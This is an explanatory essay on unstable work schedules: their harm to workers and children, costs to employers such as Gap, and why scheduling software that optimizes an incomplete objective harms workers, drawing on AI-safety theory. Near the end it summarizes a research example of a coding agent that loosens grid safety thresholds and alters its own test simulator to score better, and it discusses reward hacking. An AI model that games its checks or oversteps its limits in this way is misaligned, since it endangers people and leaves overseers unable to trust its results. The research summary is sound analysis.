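The Shift Project finds its participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements aimed at employees of particular companies. Participants get a chance to win an iPad. For the 2016–17 survey, the advertisements appeared about 5 million times, and 60,409 people answered at least some questions. The researchers analyzed the 27,792 who were paid by the hour, passed an attention check and finished the survey.

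People who respond to such an advertisement may be unhappier than those who scroll past. That would make distress look too common, but it wouldn't necessarily exaggerate the gap in distress between workers with stable and unstable schedules. The gap would look too wide if distressed workers were especially likely to respond when they also had bad schedules. To check, the researchers ran pairs of opposing advertisements, such as one about too much work and another about too few hours. The relationship between schedules and well-being was similar whichever advertisement workers answered, so recruiting through social media is a bigger problem for estimating how common distress is than for estimating how it relates to schedules. The sample also resembled a long-running national survey on some measures. For example, 50% of workers in the sample had no control over their schedules, compared with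 49% in the national data.

A more serious problem is that a worker with unstable hours may also have low pay, too few colleagues on shift and a harsh manager. The Safety Mag's *Precarious parental work is hurting children's mental health, research finds* describes how Canadian researchers sorted parents' jobs into profiles based on hours, scheduling, earnings and stability together, then compared the children across profiles. This shows how children fare under each type of job, but not how much of the difference comes from the schedule.

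Schneider and Harknett adjusted for pay, hours and time in the job, and their results held up when they compared workers within the same company. They could not rule out differences between workers in the same store. A manager may give the worst shifts to an employee who is already struggling, and a survey that each person takes once cannot show whether the distress or the bad schedule came first.

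Researchers can remove some of these differences by surveying the same people repeatedly. A worker's upbringing and personality stay much the same between surveys, so they cannot explain why she feels worse when her schedule gets worse. Woods and colleagues surveyed 1,861 workers at least three times each. When a worker's schedule became less stable, she felt less supported by friends, relatives and coworkers, although the links were somewhat weaker than in comparisons between different people.

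The link with having someone to provide a loan or housing shrank much more. One explanation is that workers from poorer families get worse schedules and also have fewer relatives with money to lend. Another is that people take longer than the two-year follow-up to use up their relatives' help. If the first explanation is right, part of the gaps in distress in the one-time results may also reflect who ends up in these jobs.

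*Work Schedule Unpredictability* (Ananat and Gassman-Pines, 2021) used daily diaries to follow 92 low-wage hourly workers with children, and found that unpredictable schedules worsened parents' mood and sleep. Daily reports let researchers compare a parent's disrupted days with her ordinary ones, when she has the same employer, wage and temperament. They also don't rely on her memory of how she slept weeks earlier. But a child's fever could both keep a parent awake and force a change in her shifts, and the diaries can't show whether the harm lasts. With only 92 parents, the size of the effect is also uncertain.

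### Which harms have the best support?

The evidence that unstable schedules cause harm is strongest for sleep. Surveys and diaries both link them to worse sleep, and sleep improved when schedules were changed. Harknett and colleagues cite a randomized experiment at the Gap that improved sleep by 6–8%, and Ananat, Gassman-Pines and Fitz-Henley (2022), in *The Effects of the Emeryville Fair Workweek Ordinance on the Daily Lives*, found that parents had less difficulty sleeping after a California city regulated schedules. The diary evidence also makes a short-term effect on mood likely. Unstable hours plausibly cause lasting distress and material hardship too, but the size of these effects is much less certain because most of the evidence compares different workers.

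The evidence linking parents' work schedules to children's outcomes is correlational. The link with childcare is the most believable because it is so direct. Children's behavior and sleep have many other causes, as does asthma, which Quinn, Perez and Schneider (2026) examine in *Parents’ precarious work schedules and children’s asthma management*.

Causal evidence is stronger for a related feature of parents' jobs, the security of their contracts. In *The Impact of Parental Job Security on Children's Health*, Fenoll, Laporta and Castello (2025) used several rounds of Spain's national health survey. They combined difference-in-differences with instrumental variables, a method that uses an outside influence on who gets a secure contract to estimate the contract's effect. A secure contract raised the probability that a worker's children were in good or very good health by 20%. The children also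 had fewer accidents and exercised more. This makes it more plausible that insecurity at work harms children, but it isn't direct evidence about schedules, because a parent with a permanent contract can still get her shifts at two days' notice.

Evidence on physical illness is even less direct. Researchers have linked irregular work to heart disease and metabolic problems, but most of this evidence concerns shift work or long hours, according to *Association between unpredictable work schedule changes and sleep disorders among wage workers*, a 2026 study of Korea and Europe. *Longitudinal employment patterns* (Han, Carrasco Saravia and colleagues, 2026) followed parents in several countries and found poorer physical and mental health among those who switched between daytime and other hours, though the strength of the link varied by country. Parents can know about such switches months ahead,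 so this study doesn't isolate the effect of unpredictability either.

Surveys of current employees can also miss people whose health has forced them out of work. *Unstable hours, unequal health* (2026) used US government survey data, linked over time, on more than 61,000 working-age people. Men with volatile hours who stayed employed were more likely to see their health decline. Among women, the harm more often appeared as shorter hours, absence or leaving work for health reasons. If unstable hours cause some of these departures, the Shift Project's comparisons understate the harm to women, because the worst-affected are no longer in the sample.

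### What would workers pay for steady hours?

Workers' choices between jobs are another way to measure the cost. Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, ran an experiment while hiring for a national call center, advertising the jobs in 68 US metropolitan areas. Each applicant chose between two job descriptions. One was for 40 hours a week, nine to five, Monday to Friday. For 640 applicants, the other was also for 40 hours a week, but the employer set different hours each week with one week's notice. Those hours could include evenings and weekends but not nights.

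The researchers randomly varied which job paid more, and by how much, up to $5 an hour. For example, if half the applicants would still choose the fixed schedule when it paid $3 an hour less, the typical applicant valued it at $3 an hour.

Some applicants weren't reading carefully. Mas and Pallais gave one group a choice that included a job whose description told them it was unavailable, and 13% chose it anyway. People who choose at random pick the wrong job only half the time, so about 26% were probably guessing. If $Y$ is the share choosing the fixed schedule and $\alpha$ is the share making such mistakes, the corrected share is

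$$\tilde{Y}=\frac{Y-\alpha}{1-2\alpha}.$$

With 14.5% making mistakes, the researchers' main estimate, an observed share of 80% becomes 92%.

After this correction, the average applicant would give up $3.41 an hour, or 20% of pay, to avoid the job with employer-set hours. A quarter of applicants would give up no more than $1.63, and another quarter at least $5.20. Women, particularly those with young children, would give up more than men to avoid irregular schedules.

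A further test suggests that the 20% figure reflects a dislike of evening and weekend work rather than of unpredictability. Mas and Pallais offered 626 other applicants a job that could also include evenings and weekends but had the same hours every week, which the employer would announce before the job began. These applicants would give up $3.42 an hour to avoid it, almost exactly the same amount as for the job whose hours changed weekly at a week's notice, so the changes added nothing measurable. Each estimate has a margin of error of about a dollar, however, so unpredictability could still cost the average worker up to about $1.30 an hour.

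The job in the experiment was also milder than many service jobs. It guaranteed 40 hours of pay and a week's notice, and it had no on-call shifts or cancellations. In the 2016–17 Shift Project survey, 34% of workers got less than a week's notice. The experiment therefore doesn't put a price on the practices most strongly linked to distress, and it doesn't contradict the evidence that they are harmful.

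Mas and Pallais asked a nationally representative group of Americans to make a similar choice, and on average they would give up 29% of their pay to avoid employer-set hours. People whose employers already varied their hours would give up 27%, and those with steadier schedules 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Workers with unstable schedules therefore don't seem to be in those jobs because they mind the schedules less.

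Workers don't seem to earn extra for unstable schedules. In US data from 2001 and 2004, hourly workers with irregular, changing schedules earned about the same as similar workers in the same industry. Mas and Pallais warn that unmeasured differences between workers make such wage comparisons unreliable, but Farkas's payroll records showed no sign of extra pay either.

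## Does unstable scheduling also cost the employer?

Workers with disrupted hours may sell less, arrive late or quit, so unstable schedules can lose the employer money too. Software that leaves out this loss contains a modeling error because it doesn't minimize the employer's true costs, and a more accurate model would save the employer money. If the loss falls on workers instead, it is an externality, and the software may be doing what the employer wants.

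### Why the remedies differ

Suppose a restaurant sometimes keeps people on past the end of their shifts without warning. Its scheduling objective could include what this costs the business:

$$\min_{a}\ \sum_{t}\left(w\,s_t + c_u\,u_t + c_o\,o_t + \ell\,r_t\right)$$

The first three terms are wages, understaffing and overstaffing, as before. In the new term, $r_t$ is the number of people kept late without notice and $\ell$ is the employer's loss per person, perhaps from lower sales or a later resignation. Software without this term treats $\ell$ as zero. Each of these workers also has a separate loss, $b$, such as a late fee at a child's nursery. An objective that counted both losses would contain $(\ell+b)\,r_t$.

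An employer that learns the size of $\ell$ has a financial reason to add it to the scheduling objective. Learning the size of $b$ doesn't change the employer's profits, so information alone gives it no such reason to act. Unless something makes the employer pay for $b$, such as a law or a union contract, or workers can refuse the hours, the schedule will reflect $b$ only if the employer chooses to give up some profit for workers' welfare.

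The earlier on-call example shows how both failures can occur together. Putting two workers on call cut the employer's average cost from $510 to $450 and cost the workers $80. Suppose on-call work also makes people quit more often, which costs the employer $20 per shift. If the model included that cost, the on-call plan would come to $470, and the employer would still choose it. If resignations cost $70 per shift, the plan would come to $520, and the employer would drop it. In both cases the model still leaves out the workers' $80, so their loss doesn't affect the choice.

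### The Gap experiment

The best evidence on the employer's losses comes from a nine-month experiment at Gap, the clothing chain. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment, which ran in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. Managers agreed to take part before they knew which group their store would join. The researchers randomly assigned 25 stores and put the other three, which had tested the scheduling practices in advance, in the treatment group, for a total of 19 treatment stores and 9 control stores.

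Managers in the treatment stores agreed to try a package of five practices. They standardized the times at which shifts began and ended, gave each employee steadier days and hours, and offered a core group a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week. Employees could swap shifts through an app without involving a manager. Gap also paid for extra staff in 13 of the 19 stores at times when the researchers expected more staff to raise sales. Gap's scheduling software kept producing schedules with the same objective as before, and managers overrode it to put the practices into effect.

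Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, found that the package raised productivity, measured as sales per hour of labor, by 5.1%. Sales rose by 3.3% and labor fell by 1.8%. These are intent-to-treat estimates, which compare all the treatment stores with all the control stores, regardless of how closely each manager followed the package. A model that adjusted for adherence estimated a productivity gain of 16.4%, according to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*. The 5.1% figure is safer because it compares the stores as they were randomly assigned.

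In the first report on the experiment, Williams and colleagues estimated that median sales rose by 7%, which they valued at $2.9 million across the treatment stores over 35 weeks. The later estimate is less than half as large, and the $2.9 million is revenue before subtracting the cost of the clothes sold. But the extra staff cost only about $31,200, so the package probably paid for itself even on the lower estimate.

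Treatment stores sold to a larger share of their visitors and sold more expensive items. Equitable Growth attributes the labor saving to employees being more punctual. When a cashier arrives late, a colleague may have to stay on or skip a break, and the company pays for the extra time. Regular start times made it easier for employees to remember when to leave home and which bus to catch. Overall turnover didn't change, but more of the experienced staff stayed.

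Some of the labor saving may have come from paying workers for fewer hours, although Equitable Growth reports that it did not come from cutting scheduled hours. Williams and colleagues found that employees were scheduled for an average of 16.6 hours a week while the package was in effect, compared with 17.7 otherwise. In the second quarter of 2016, employees worked 18.3 hours a week in treatment stores, compared with 19.9 in control stores. About half of the part-time staff who answered a survey wanted more hours, so a shorter week was a loss for many of them.

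### What the control stores already had

Just before the experiment, Gap ended on-call shifts, one of the most disruptive scheduling practices, and introduced two weeks' notice at all its US stores, including the control stores. The 5.1% gain therefore comes from the five further practices, and the experiment cannot show whether these two earlier changes made Gap any money. The five practices might have a larger effect at a chain that still uses on-call shifts, or a smaller one if they work only when employees already have good notice.

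Even in the treatment stores, schedules became only a little more stable. While the package was in effect, 41% of shifts began or ended at least 15 minutes away from the posted time, compared with 46% otherwise. A 5% rise in productivity is surprising for such a small improvement. The extra staff may explain part of the gain, since the researchers chose stores where more staff were likely to increase sales. That part would also reflect a modeling error by Gap, but about how many people to schedule rather than how steady their hours should be. With only 28 stores, a few unusual ones could also affect the result. The experiment is good evidence that the package as a whole was profitable, and weaker evidence that steadier hours alone would be.

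### Did Gap's workers benefit?

The researchers also surveyed employees before and during the experiment, and 697 of the 1,447 eligible workers answered at least once. Williams, Lambert and colleagues found in *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report* that workers in the treatment stores rated their sleep 6–8% better because of the package. The gain was about 0.2 points on a four-point scale and held up under several statistical models.

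Other benefits were less certain. Stress fell slightly overall, but the change could easily be due to chance. Headaches, stomachaches and similar symptoms became somewhat less frequent, again without clear statistical support. Reported financial difficulties fell in the models that adjusted for household income, but there was no clear change in food insecurity or in conflict between work and family.

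Stress fell by 15% among parents and by 9% among people with a second job. But only 18% of the workers were parents, and testing several subgroups makes it more likely that one will show a large effect by chance. These results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

Workers in both groups had two weeks' notice and no on-call shifts, so the comparison leaves out any benefit from those changes. Workers who commented on them liked them and mentioned benefits to their health and home life. But a package that raised sales had no clear effect on some of the hardships researchers most associate with unstable schedules. An employer that adopted only the practices that paid for themselves might leave much of the harm in place.

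### What happens when a server has to stay late?

The restaurant study *Call to Duty* isolates the effect of notice better than the Gap experiment does. Masoud Kamalahmadi, Qiuping Yu and Yong-Pin Zhou analyzed 1,444,044 transactions from 25 restaurants in one US chain between January and September 2016. The restaurants posted shifts a week ahead. Managers could then add a shift at short notice, usually two days, or ask a server who was already working to stay on. Hourly pay was the same in every case.

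Yu explains the method in an article for Brookings. The researchers compared the size of customers' checks when the same server worked with different amounts of notice. They adjusted for party size, the time of day, the number of tables the server had and how many customers she had already served that day. The last adjustment matters because a server who stays late is also more tired. The restaurants assigned customers to servers in turn, so the servers who stayed on did not systematically get customers who spent less. Managers tend to extend shifts on unexpectedly busy days, and the busyness itself could affect check size, so the researchers used instrumental variables to correct for it.

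According to INFORMS's *New Research Shows Unpredictable Work Schedules Impact Restaurant Revenue* (2021), servers' checks were 4.4% smaller when they stayed past their shifts without advance notice. For a server who would normally sell $375 of food and drink in two and a half hours, that is $16.50 in lost sales. Meals took just as long, but servers did less to suggest extra or more expensive dishes. The drop was larger among less skilled servers and at weekends or outside rush hours.

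Servers who took an extra shift at about two days' notice sold as much as they did on regular shifts. The best salespeople sold 4.3% more, while the weakest sold 1.9% less. Yu suggests the money made up for the inconvenience. An added shift lasted about six hours, compared with two and a half hours for a same-day extension. The notice also gave servers some time to rearrange their plans.

The researchers then built a scheduling model that included the 4.4% loss. Its best schedules assigned more servers in advance and relied less on same-day extensions, which raised expected profit by up to 1%. The researchers didn't test these schedules in restaurants, and the predicted gain is small. A restaurant with $100,000 in annual profit would make at most another $1,000. In the University of Miami's *Study* (2020), Kamalahmadi predicts that managers will give longer notice once they know about the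 loss. Telling them is the natural way to correct a modeling error, but some may not think the change is worth the trouble.

### Where the employer's interest runs out

In the same study, managers also canceled hours when business was slow. The researchers found no immediate effect on sales, either for the server who lost the hours or for the colleagues who worked through them. A corrected objective based on these results would still assign no cost to cancellations, so it would not protect workers from them, even though canceled shifts had some of the strongest links to distress in the Shift Project's surveys. Cancellations may cost the employer later if they make people quit, which the study did not measure.

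Servers sold just as much with two days' notice, so Yu suggests that lawmakers consider requiring only a few days' notice instead of two weeks. This would preserve most of the employer's flexibility, and some servers may welcome the extra shift. But a worker's sales are a poor measure of how much a shift burdens her. She may sell as many desserts as usual after paying a neighbor to watch her children. Servers who could not rearrange their lives in two days may also have turned the shift down, and their difficulties would then be missing from the sales data.

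### Do regular hours make people faster?

A worker can have plenty of notice and still have irregular hours. Lu, Du and Peng (2022), in *The Impact of Schedule Consistency on Shift Worker Productivity*, studied this at two stores of a grocery chain in the Pacific Northwest, where all cashiers got about the same notice. They measured productivity as items scanned per second, using scanner records of 1.2 million shopping baskets from 126 cashiers over two years.

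They defined two kinds of consistency, both based on the previous four weeks. Hour-of-the-day consistency is the share of a cashier's working days on which she worked a given hour. If she worked seven days and five of them included 9 to 10 a.m., her score for that hour is 5/7, or 71%. Day-of-the-week consistency is the share of her working weeks in which she worked on a given day. If she worked in three of the four weeks, and on Monday in two of them, her score for Monday is 2/3, or 67%.

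| Change in consistency | All cashiers | New hires |
|---|---|---|
| Hour of the day, from 0 to 100% | +0.95% | +3.39% |
| Day of the week, from 0 to 100% | +1.63% | +7.93% |

The table shows how much faster cashiers worked when their schedules went from completely inconsistent to completely consistent. For all cashiers, the gain between a schedule near the bottom of the actual range and one near the top was 0.77% for hours and 1.22% for days. The figures for new hires are less typical than they look, because in Lu and colleagues' model the benefit shrinks as a cashier gains experience or as the other kind of consistency improves. The 7.93% therefore applies to someone who is just starting and whose hours have no consistency at all.

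The researchers compared each cashier with herself and adjusted for many other factors, including day, hour, checkout terminal and basket size. But they did not assign schedules at random, and faster cashiers tended to have more consistent ones. A change in a cashier's life could also have affected both her hours and her speed. Cashiers were about 4% slower after a clopening, though this estimate was only marginally significant.

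Lu and colleagues note that mathematical staffing models typically treat workers as equally productive whatever their schedule. The scheduling formula does the same, because each worker adds one to $s_t$, whether she has worked that slot for months or never before. A gain of around 1% per cashier is modest, but an employer might get it without extra staff if it can give the same people the same total hours in a steadier pattern. Managers often reserve steady schedules for long-serving employees, but this study suggests that new employees need them more.

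### Does instability make people quit?

Replacing workers may be the employer's largest hidden cost. In Farkas's payroll data, workers were more likely to leave if their hours varied a lot or they worked fewer hours than scheduled. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that turnover cost one department-store chain as much as 20% of its payroll.

Gallino and Apaolaza (2026), in *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*, looked for the causes of turnover in records of 280 million shifts worked by 1.3 million people at 20 US retail chains. They began with 166 measures of scheduling, including notice, rest between shifts, approval of time off and whether colleagues got better treatment. They used LASSO regression, a statistical method that keeps only the few predictors that best explain an outcome, and ran it separately for each company, state and type of worker.

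Chains that gave two to three weeks' notice lost about 5% of their workers a month, compared with 7–8% at those that gave less than a week. But one chain that gave 12 days' notice lost less than 4% a month, while another with similar notice lost workers at almost twice that rate. Short rests and long runs of working days mattered most to part-time and new employees, while full-time and long-serving employees responded more to fairness and consistency. Irregular working days were the strongest predictor of turnover in the Midwest and South. At two of the chains, scheduling had almost no effect on turnover.

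These results cast doubt on whether any single scheduling reform would save every employer money. They are weaker evidence about why people leave, because LASSO finds predictors, not causes. When measures rise and fall together, as notice and consistency often do, small differences in the data can determine which one LASSO keeps. The chains may therefore differ less than these results suggest.

Gallino and Apaolaza recommend that employers identify the practices that predict turnover at each site and fix those first. That would correct a modeling error, but it could also direct help away from workers who have few other options. A parent in a town with few jobs may put up with on-call shifts for years. She looks like a success in the turnover data, and an employer following the advice would see no reason to change her schedule.

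### Why do employers keep the practice?

Competition may not eliminate unstable schedules even if they cost employers money, partly because lost sales are harder to measure than wages. A store's payroll records show every hour it paid for, but it has no record of a customer who leaves because she can't find anyone to fetch her size. Williams and colleagues found that Gap didn't track the time managers spent on scheduling either. The manager of one large store said scheduling had taken three days, but took four hours with steadier schedules.

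Better measurement may not help if the people who know about the losses don't control the budget. Gap gave each store a weekly allowance of hours based on its sales forecast, and managers got into trouble for exceeding it. One manager described emails to the whole district that highlighted over-budget stores in red. A manager may know that an extra cashier would pay for herself and still send her home, because he treats the budget almost as a constraint, even though the company would earn more by relaxing it.

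Employers may also have more room to steady people's hours than they think. At the Gap stores, changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the week-to-week variation in payroll hours. Some of the rest came from headquarters, and some from employees who couldn't work as planned.

The remaining possibility is that flexibility does save many employers money. Farkas found that small businesses made schedules less predictable after a rise in the minimum wage, as we would expect if cutting hours at short notice saves on wages. Businesses that overlooked the hidden costs would do the same, so this doesn't prove that the savings are real. But the restaurant study found no immediate loss of sales from short notice or cancellations, which supports the idea that those practices save money.

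The practices that companies have adopted voluntarily fit this explanation. Walmart introduced more consistent schedules and app-based shift swapping, both part of the Gap package. Gap moved toward offering extra hours to existing staff before hiring. But when the experiment ended, Gap shortened its notice period from two weeks to ten days, even though stores had published nearly 90% of their schedules on time. Because the control stores also had two weeks' notice, Gap had no evidence from the experiment that the longer notice earned it anything.

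## Why can better optimization of an incomplete objective make things worse?

An employer can leave workers' losses out of a scheduling objective without wishing anyone harm. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argue in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an objective focused on one part of the world may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest. They imagine a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. Such a system may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task.

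The same can happen with a schedule. Suppose canceling a cashier's shift saves the store one dollar and ruins her week. A busy manager may never notice the dollar, but software that searches thousands of possible schedules can find it. Better software finds more of these small savings, including those that hurt workers far more than they help the store.

### A manager and an optimizer with the same goal

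Let $v$, from 0 to 1, be the share of a store's hours that the employer decides on the day they are worked. At $v=0$ the posted schedule is final, and at $v=1$ workers don't know any of their hours until that day. Suppose, for illustration, that the employer gains $10v-2v^2$ from this flexibility and the workers lose $12v^2$. The employer's gain grows more slowly as $v$ rises because the employer makes the most useful changes first. The workers' loss grows faster as $v$ rises because a person can plan around one uncertain shift more easily than around a whole uncertain week.

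| Outcome | $v$ | Employer's gain | Workers' loss | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager working by hand | 0.300 | 2.82 | 1.08 | 1.74 |
| Best joint value | 0.357 | 3.32 | 1.53 | 1.79 |
| Software maximizing the employer's gain | 1.000 | 8.00 | 12.00 | −4.00 |

The manager has the same objective as the software, but she runs out of time at a $v$ of 0.3, which accidentally protects the workers. A slightly better tool would raise the joint value a little, up to a $v$ of about 0.36. Beyond about 0.41, the employer and workers together are worse off than they were with the manager, and beyond about 0.71 they would do better with no flexibility at all. The software goes to 1 because the employer's gain is still rising there.

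### The theorem on missing attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general version of this result. In its model, a person delegates work to a robot. The state of the world, $s$, is a list of $L$ attributes, and the person's utility, $U(s)$, rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s)\le 0$ are possible. $C$ also rises with each attribute, so increasing one uses resources that could have gone to another. Each attribute $i$ cannot fall below a floor, $b_i$.

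The person gives the robot a proxy, an objective that stands in for her real one but includes only some of the attributes. The robot then gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible. Both functions and the proxy are continuous, and the proxy increases with every attribute it includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

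How much harm this does depends on how low the omitted attributes can fall. One of the paper's examples is a website that recommends content, whose utility is the sum of its ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100, so the site does best with 5 of each, for a total utility of 20. If it optimizes a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. The floor of zero limits the loss, leaving a total utility of 14.1.

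Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Choose any level of utility $u$, however low. Optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually bring utility down to $u$ or below if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor and the set

$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and }\ U(s)\ge u\}$$

is compact for every $u$. Compact here means closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. The theorem also works in reverse, because without compactness there is no such guarantee for every proxy.

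The proof takes $u$ as the lowest utility the person would tolerate. Compactness guarantees that one of the states she would tolerate scores highest on the proxy. From that state, the robot can slightly reduce an omitted attribute, provided its floor is low enough, and use the freed resources to raise a named one. The new state scores higher on the proxy than every tolerable state, so it must be intolerable. A robot that maximizes the proxy therefore cannot end in a state the person would tolerate.

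The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Early on, trading some of an omitted attribute for a named one may be worthwhile. But each further unit of the named attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses, and eventually the trade does more harm than good. In the website example, utility rises at first and then falls, whichever two attributes the proxy names.

### Two remedies

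Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two ways to avoid this. One is to keep every omitted attribute at its starting level while the robot improves the others, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. In the scheduling example, a rule that workers' losses may not exceed 1.08 would hold $v$ at 0.3, and the software would have to look for savings elsewhere. This is difficult because the robot must avoid changing many things that nobody has listed.

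The other remedy is to let the person revise the proxy as the robot works. At each review, she names the attributes that currently matter most to her relative to the resources they use. This guarantees an improvement if the robot changes the world little between reviews and wastes nothing. A robot that might destroy an omitted attribute for almost no gain is safe only if she turns it off at once.

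Suppose someone reviews the store's schedule each time $v$ rises by 0.1. At 0.3, a small further increase benefits the employer by 8.8 per unit of $v$ and harms the workers by 7.2, so it is worth making. At 0.4, the figures are 8.4 and 9.6, so the reviewer should lower $v$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining their two remedies can lead to the best possible state.

Both remedies depend on someone who cares about the omitted attribute. In a store, the reviewer is usually the employer, who sees the 8.8 in the accounts but has no figure for the 7.2.

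### Which conditions hold in scheduling?

Scheduling meets the theorem's basic condition, an incomplete objective, because products such as Workday's leave advance notice, on-call shifts and cancellations out of their goals. Workday's goals do include week-to-week consistency, so the theorem gives no reason to expect consistency to fall to its minimum as long as the objective gives it some weight.

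The trade-off between the attributes an objective includes and those it omits holds only in part. Canceling a shift on a slow day saves wages at the worker's expense. But unpredictable hours can also lower sales, as they did when restaurants kept servers late without notice. In those cases, unpredictability frees no resources, so maximizing the employer's gain need not minimize predictability.

The condition for unlimited loss fails here because notice cannot fall below zero, the law limits some hours, and workers can quit. Suppose the staff would leave if they lost more than 3. The software would have to stop at a $v$ of 0.5, where the joint value is 1.5, lower than with the manager but still positive. If the staff had few other job options and would put up with a loss of 6.75, the software would go to a $v$ of 0.75, and the joint value would be about −0.4. Scheduling software can thus push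 workers' losses up to a limit, and workers with fewer alternatives can lose more before they quit.

Real scheduling is also less fully optimized than the model assumes, because managers override much of what the software proposes. Neither the theorem nor Farkas's payroll records can show how much $v$ rises in practice when the software improves.

### What newer theory adds

Theories from 2025 and 2026 cover cases where an omitted good shrinks without disappearing. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an AI agent that divides limited effort among several kinds of quality, only some of which its evaluators measure. The agent gives a measured quality the weight $\lambda r+(1-\lambda)w$ and an unmeasured one only $(1-\lambda)w$, where $w$ is how much the quality really matters, $r$ is its weight in the evaluation, and $\lambda$ is how far the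 evaluation, rather than the real goal, drives the agent.

The model comes from economists' work on human employees, so it also applies to a store manager. Suppose she has ten hours a week for scheduling, and that matching staff to demand and keeping hours steady matter equally. If each result grows with the square root of the time she spends on it, she should spend five hours on each. If headquarters measures only the match to demand, and $\lambda$ is one half with $w$ and $r$ both 1, her weights become 1 for matching demand and 0.5 for steadiness, so she spends eight hours on the first and two on the second. Wang and Huang note that the distortion weakens when effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one, which fits the evidence that some steadiness pays for itself.

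They also argue that the problem grows as AI agents gain more tools, because the tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so evaluators fall behind unless their budget grows as quickly as the number of pairs.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to supply to make a fixed objective safe for a very capable system. In one of their examples, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator meant to test its code. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to do so much damage.

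The designer could forbid each of these tricks after discovering it, but there are too many to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the information needed is at least the product of two quantities. One is roughly what it takes to identify a safe outcome. The other grows as any particular outcome becomes harder to reach, because the system then needs many safe alternatives. For example, a scheduler given only one acceptable roster would have none left as soon as somebody called in sick.

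Their main result assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives the system no information about any other. They relax this assumption by grouping outcomes of equal value, but learning the value of one group still gives no information about the others. In scheduling, the value of one outcome can indicate the value of others. A designer who learns that late cancellations hurt people on Tuesdays can reasonably expect the same on Wednesdays, so a few well-chosen rules may cover most of the harm.

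Marklund and colleagues also prove that an imperfect objective can be useful if the designer limits how hard the system pursues it, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The store manager's 0.3 illustrates this, since some flexibility was better than none and complete flexibility was worse. However, the theorem guarantees only that some suitable objective and limit exist. Finding the best limit in the example requires knowing the workers' loss, which the objective omits.

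Optimization can also go wrong when an objective leaves nothing out but contains errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines this through Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If software compares thousands of rosters using imperfect cost estimates, the roster with the lowest estimated cost is likely to be one whose cost the software underestimated. When very large errors are common enough compared with real differences in quality, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful. More accurate data would reduce this problem but would not add a missing cost to the objective.

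### The objective as an incomplete contract

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI system's reward function to an employment or business contract. Economists and lawyers have long studied the gaps in such contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party should do and receive in every possible situation, but people cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some facts. Designers of objectives face similar limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

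All three reasons apply to a scheduling objective. The designer may never have thought about a cashier's evening class. A buyer may not think a penalty for late schedule changes is worth setting up. The strain on the cashier's family is hard to measure.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield return to the robot and the vase to explain how people cope with such gaps. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes will still walk around the vase, because law and custom add implied terms. If she broke it, she would expect to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed. They argue that AI systems will need a similar ability to judge what a community would consider wrong. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which may learn to give long answers because evaluators mistake length for helpfulness.

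A store manager fills gaps in this way when she avoids scheduling a student during an exam that nobody entered in the system. But implied terms protect workers only where the harm violates law or custom. Most US states let employers send hourly workers home early without pay for the lost hours, so software that had learned the prevailing norms perfectly might classify the practice as acceptable.

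Another lesson from the economics of contracts is that when an employer can measure only part of a job, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest. Schools may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test scores, because bonuses encourage teachers to neglect creative problem-solving. Gap created a strong incentive of this kind by pressing managers to stay within budget. Easing that pressure might give managers more room to keep hours steady, even if headquarters never found a way to measure steadiness.

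The comparison is limited because the mover's contract is with the owner of the vase, who can demand payment if the mover breaks it, while the cashier has no part in the instructions her employer gives its software. Her own contract usually lets the employer decide her hours, so the gaps in both the contract and the instructions favor the employer.

### Misaligned with whom?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns one person whose utility falls because she left something she values out of the objective. They leave combining several people's preferences to future work. In the scheduling example, the employer's gain instead rises from 2.82 to 8. The theorem applies there only if $U$ represents the interests of the employer and the workers together, and somebody has to decide how to combine them.

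The table adds up the dollars, which gives a cashier's dollar the same weight as a retail chain's. Better software can't settle whether that weighting is right. Someone who thinks a dollar matters twice as much to the cashier would count the workers' loss as $24v^2$. The best $v$ would then be about 0.19, so the manager's 0.3 would already be too high.

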